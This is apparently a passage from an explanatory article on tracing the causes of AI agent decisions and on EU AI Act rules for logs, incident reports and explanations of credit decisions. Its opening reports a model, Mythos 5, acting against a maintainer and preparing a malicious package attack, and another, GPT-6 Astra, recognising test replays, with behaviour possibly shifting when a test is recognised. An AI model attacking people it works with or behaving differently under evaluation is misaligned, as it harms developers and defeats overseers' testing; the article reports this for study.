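A model may take harmful actions more often if it recognises that it is in a simulation and less often if it recognises that it is in an alignment test, so either kind of recognition can bias the measured rate of these actions. The model may also recognise either situation without writing it down.

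The institute's replays began when Mythos 5 had already acted against the maintainer and was about to submit malicious code, so they test why it continued and give little evidence about why it began. Anthropic's edits at actions 58 and 67 came before the model had committed to the PyPI attack, so they are better evidence about how that attack started.

Replays may also become less useful as models get better at detecting them. In 89% of runs of the institute's larger test, GPT-6 Astra's output included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident because they could not be confident that its behaviour reflected what it would do on the real internet.

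## What European law requires to be recorded and explained

Anthropic could look for the causes of its models' attacks because it had the weights, the transcripts and the training records. A refused loan applicant has none of these and depends on what the law makes companies record and disclose. In the European Union, many of the relevant rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that is strictest on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that buys its loan agent from a software company is a deployer.

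Four articles matter most for tracing a decision:

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Start date for Annex III uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | Report and investigate serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Explain a decision to the person affected | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

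### Logs with no minimum content

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The logs must record events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the system after it goes on the market, and to let deployers monitor its operation. None of this requires knowing what caused a particular decision. The logs of a lender's AI agent might show that refusals rose sharply after an update, but not why the agent refused any one applicant.

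The article sets a minimum content only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Mahale points out that the Act sets no such minimum for credit scoring. Annex IV requires a description of how a system's software components "build on or feed into each other", but this covers the general design, not what happened in a particular run.

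Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but the Commission's request to the European standards bodies asks only for a logging standard that covers "all elements referred to in Article 12", which refers back to the Act. A draft standard was open for comment until 20 August 2026. It may be more specific, but Mahale could not read it because drafts at that stage are not public.

Under *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with their other financial services records. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system, for ten years, up to twenty times as long as the logs of its decisions.

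Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a legal dispute can take years. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, received a case about an Austrian credit assessment in March 2022 and decided it in February 2025. An applicant who complains at once may get the lender to preserve the logs, but someone who learns a year later that similar applicants got loans may find that the logs have been deleted.

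### An explanation before there are logs

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the main duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Articles 73 and 86 are in a different chapter of the Act and kept their original date. Article 86 therefore gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that the Act does not require anyone to log until December 2027.

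That right may not apply to many systems yet. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to it only if its design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, Article 111(2) would exempt a private lender's current system from Article 86 too. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed. Mahale treats the right as already in force, which fits its start date, but a lender could dispute this.

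Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers its impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.

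A lender might answer that an AI system recommended refusal, a loan officer accepted the recommendation, and the main element was a debt ratio of 45%. All of this could be true even if the refusal came from an outdated policy document that the applicant would never learn about.

Mahale reads the article narrowly and finds nothing in it about how the system produced its output. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must include the specific data used and how the system reached the outcome, because people cannot complain about errors they don't know about. The article's wording favours Mahale's reading. BEUC's case rests on the purpose of the right, and on the Court of Justice having interpreted a similar right in data protection law by its purpose.

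### Investigating a serious incident

*Article 73* is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to trace causes. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. It must then investigate, and under paragraph 6 it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

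Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a loan system could qualify. But the causal link that triggers a report is between the whole system and the harm, so a provider could establish it without knowing whether a retrieved document, a tool or the model was responsible.

The restriction on altering the system still allows most causal tests, because editing a prompt or patching an activation in a copy does not change the original. Replacing the deployed model before anyone has saved its weights could destroy the evidence. Article 73 doesn't specify what records the investigation should use. The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents, but such an order can't recover random draws that nobody recorded.

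### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For many refused applicants, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the more important source, because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what a person must be told about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining the assessment, and another asked the Court of Justice what the company now had to provide.

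According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. As datenschutz-notizen quotes the judgment, this description must cover how the company used her data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile", so a general account of how it scores people would not be enough.

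Handing over the algorithm would not be enough either, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the Court also rejected a description of every step in the computation. A complete record of a forward pass would fail for the same reason. The Court asks for far less detail than a full causal chain contains, but the details the company gives must match what happened.

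The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the but-for test, so changing one item at a time would not help an applicant refused on two grounds that were each sufficient on their own. A test limited to personal data would also miss causes such as an outdated policy or an unlucky random draw.

Companies cannot refuse outright by citing trade secrets. They have to give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

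Two further rules widen the right for people seeking credit, according to SmarterArticles. The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has also entitled consumers to an explanation and human review whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

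### Four levels of record

Mahale proposes four levels of record for agents, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the record makes possible | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring the system as a whole | Technical documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
| L1 | Reconstructing the steps behind one decision | The order and type of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and the rule that determined the outcome |
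| L2 | Changing one step and replaying the rest | The source of each random draw, token probabilities, software and hardware versions, which tools are safe to rerun, and outside data with the time the agent read it |
| L3 | Defending the findings against a challenge | Records that last as long as the documentation, a way to join different companies' records, and a count of the cases in which a measure was undefined |

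The Act will require an L0 record. Causal tests on a particular run need an L2 record, because it lets an investigator change a step while keeping the original random draws. With an L1 record and the same model, an investigator could still rerun the agent with fresh draws, but would learn only about the agent's general tendencies.

Storing the token probabilities is the most expensive requirement. Without them, a step's effect can still be estimated, but less precisely. Some L3 requirements need other companies' cooperation, so no provider can meet them alone. Keeping applicants' records for ten years might also conflict with the GDPR's limits on storing personal data, a question Mahale leaves open.

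No company has yet tried to meet the specification, which covers only the agent's steps. Even an L3 record therefore need not include activations or training data. Such a record could help show that a retrieved policy caused the refusal, but not how the 45% figure affected the network's internal computation.

### Should AI decisions need better explanations than human ones?

Debevoise argues that for most uses it is enough to explain AI decisions as well as human ones, and that companies can already do this. A loan officer can't say exactly how much each factor counted, or whether her view of the economy made her more cautious. US credit law requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal, which Debevoise calls "rationale explainability", but not to explain how every factor combined. A doctor can likewise treat an infection without tracing every cell and virus involved.

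This is a good argument against demanding a complete causal chain for every refusal, but a weaker defence of reasons that nobody has checked. Debevoise itself expects a language model's explanation of its own output to be almost certainly inaccurate, so the main reasons need another source. In the mortgage audit, one model's explanation cited credit history when the application contained none. Loan officers rationalise too, but while a lender can't return an officer to the same state of mind and change one figure, it can rerun a model that way if it kept the necessary records.

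The opposing worry is that companies will meet their obligations with explanations that only sound right. SmarterArticles calls such explanations hollow because they are technically correct and legally defensible but almost useless to the person who receives them. It cites the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski, who describes technical explanations as a "regulatory fiction", and German research arguing that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. BEUC fears that Article 86 could become a formality without clear guidelines.

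Suppose a lender refuses a loan and its letter cites a debt ratio of 45%. The figure is correct and high debt is a normal reason for refusal, but the model would have approved the same application from another neighbourhood. The letter would hardly meet the Court's requirement to describe the principles "actually applied", yet neither the applicant nor a judge could tell that from reading it. To find out, someone would have to change the neighbourhood figures and run the model again.

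### When the company that must explain lacks the evidence

The lender often could not run that test itself. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), observe that the organisation with the duty to explain often doesn't have the evidence. Companies frequently log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. Such logs don't even meet L1, although Mahale believes most monitoring tools can already provide that level.

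Article 86 makes this mismatch worse because it requires the deployer to explain the decision to the applicant but places no such duty on the provider, which usually knows far more about the system's internals. If the provider rents its model from another company, that company holds the weights and may replace the model at any time. The Act only requires each company to retain logs under its own control, so perhaps nobody has to keep the whole trajectory.

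Logs do not capture all the relevant evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that when people and AI systems work together, recording inputs, outputs and tool calls does not satisfy Article 12, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, if a loan officer approves every recommendation within seconds, the log may show only that a human made the final decision.

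A lender can partly close the gap by contractually requiring its suppliers to keep model versions and run records for as long as applicants can challenge a refusal. The lender needs this agreement before the system makes its first decision, because suppliers can't provide random draws or token probabilities they never stored.
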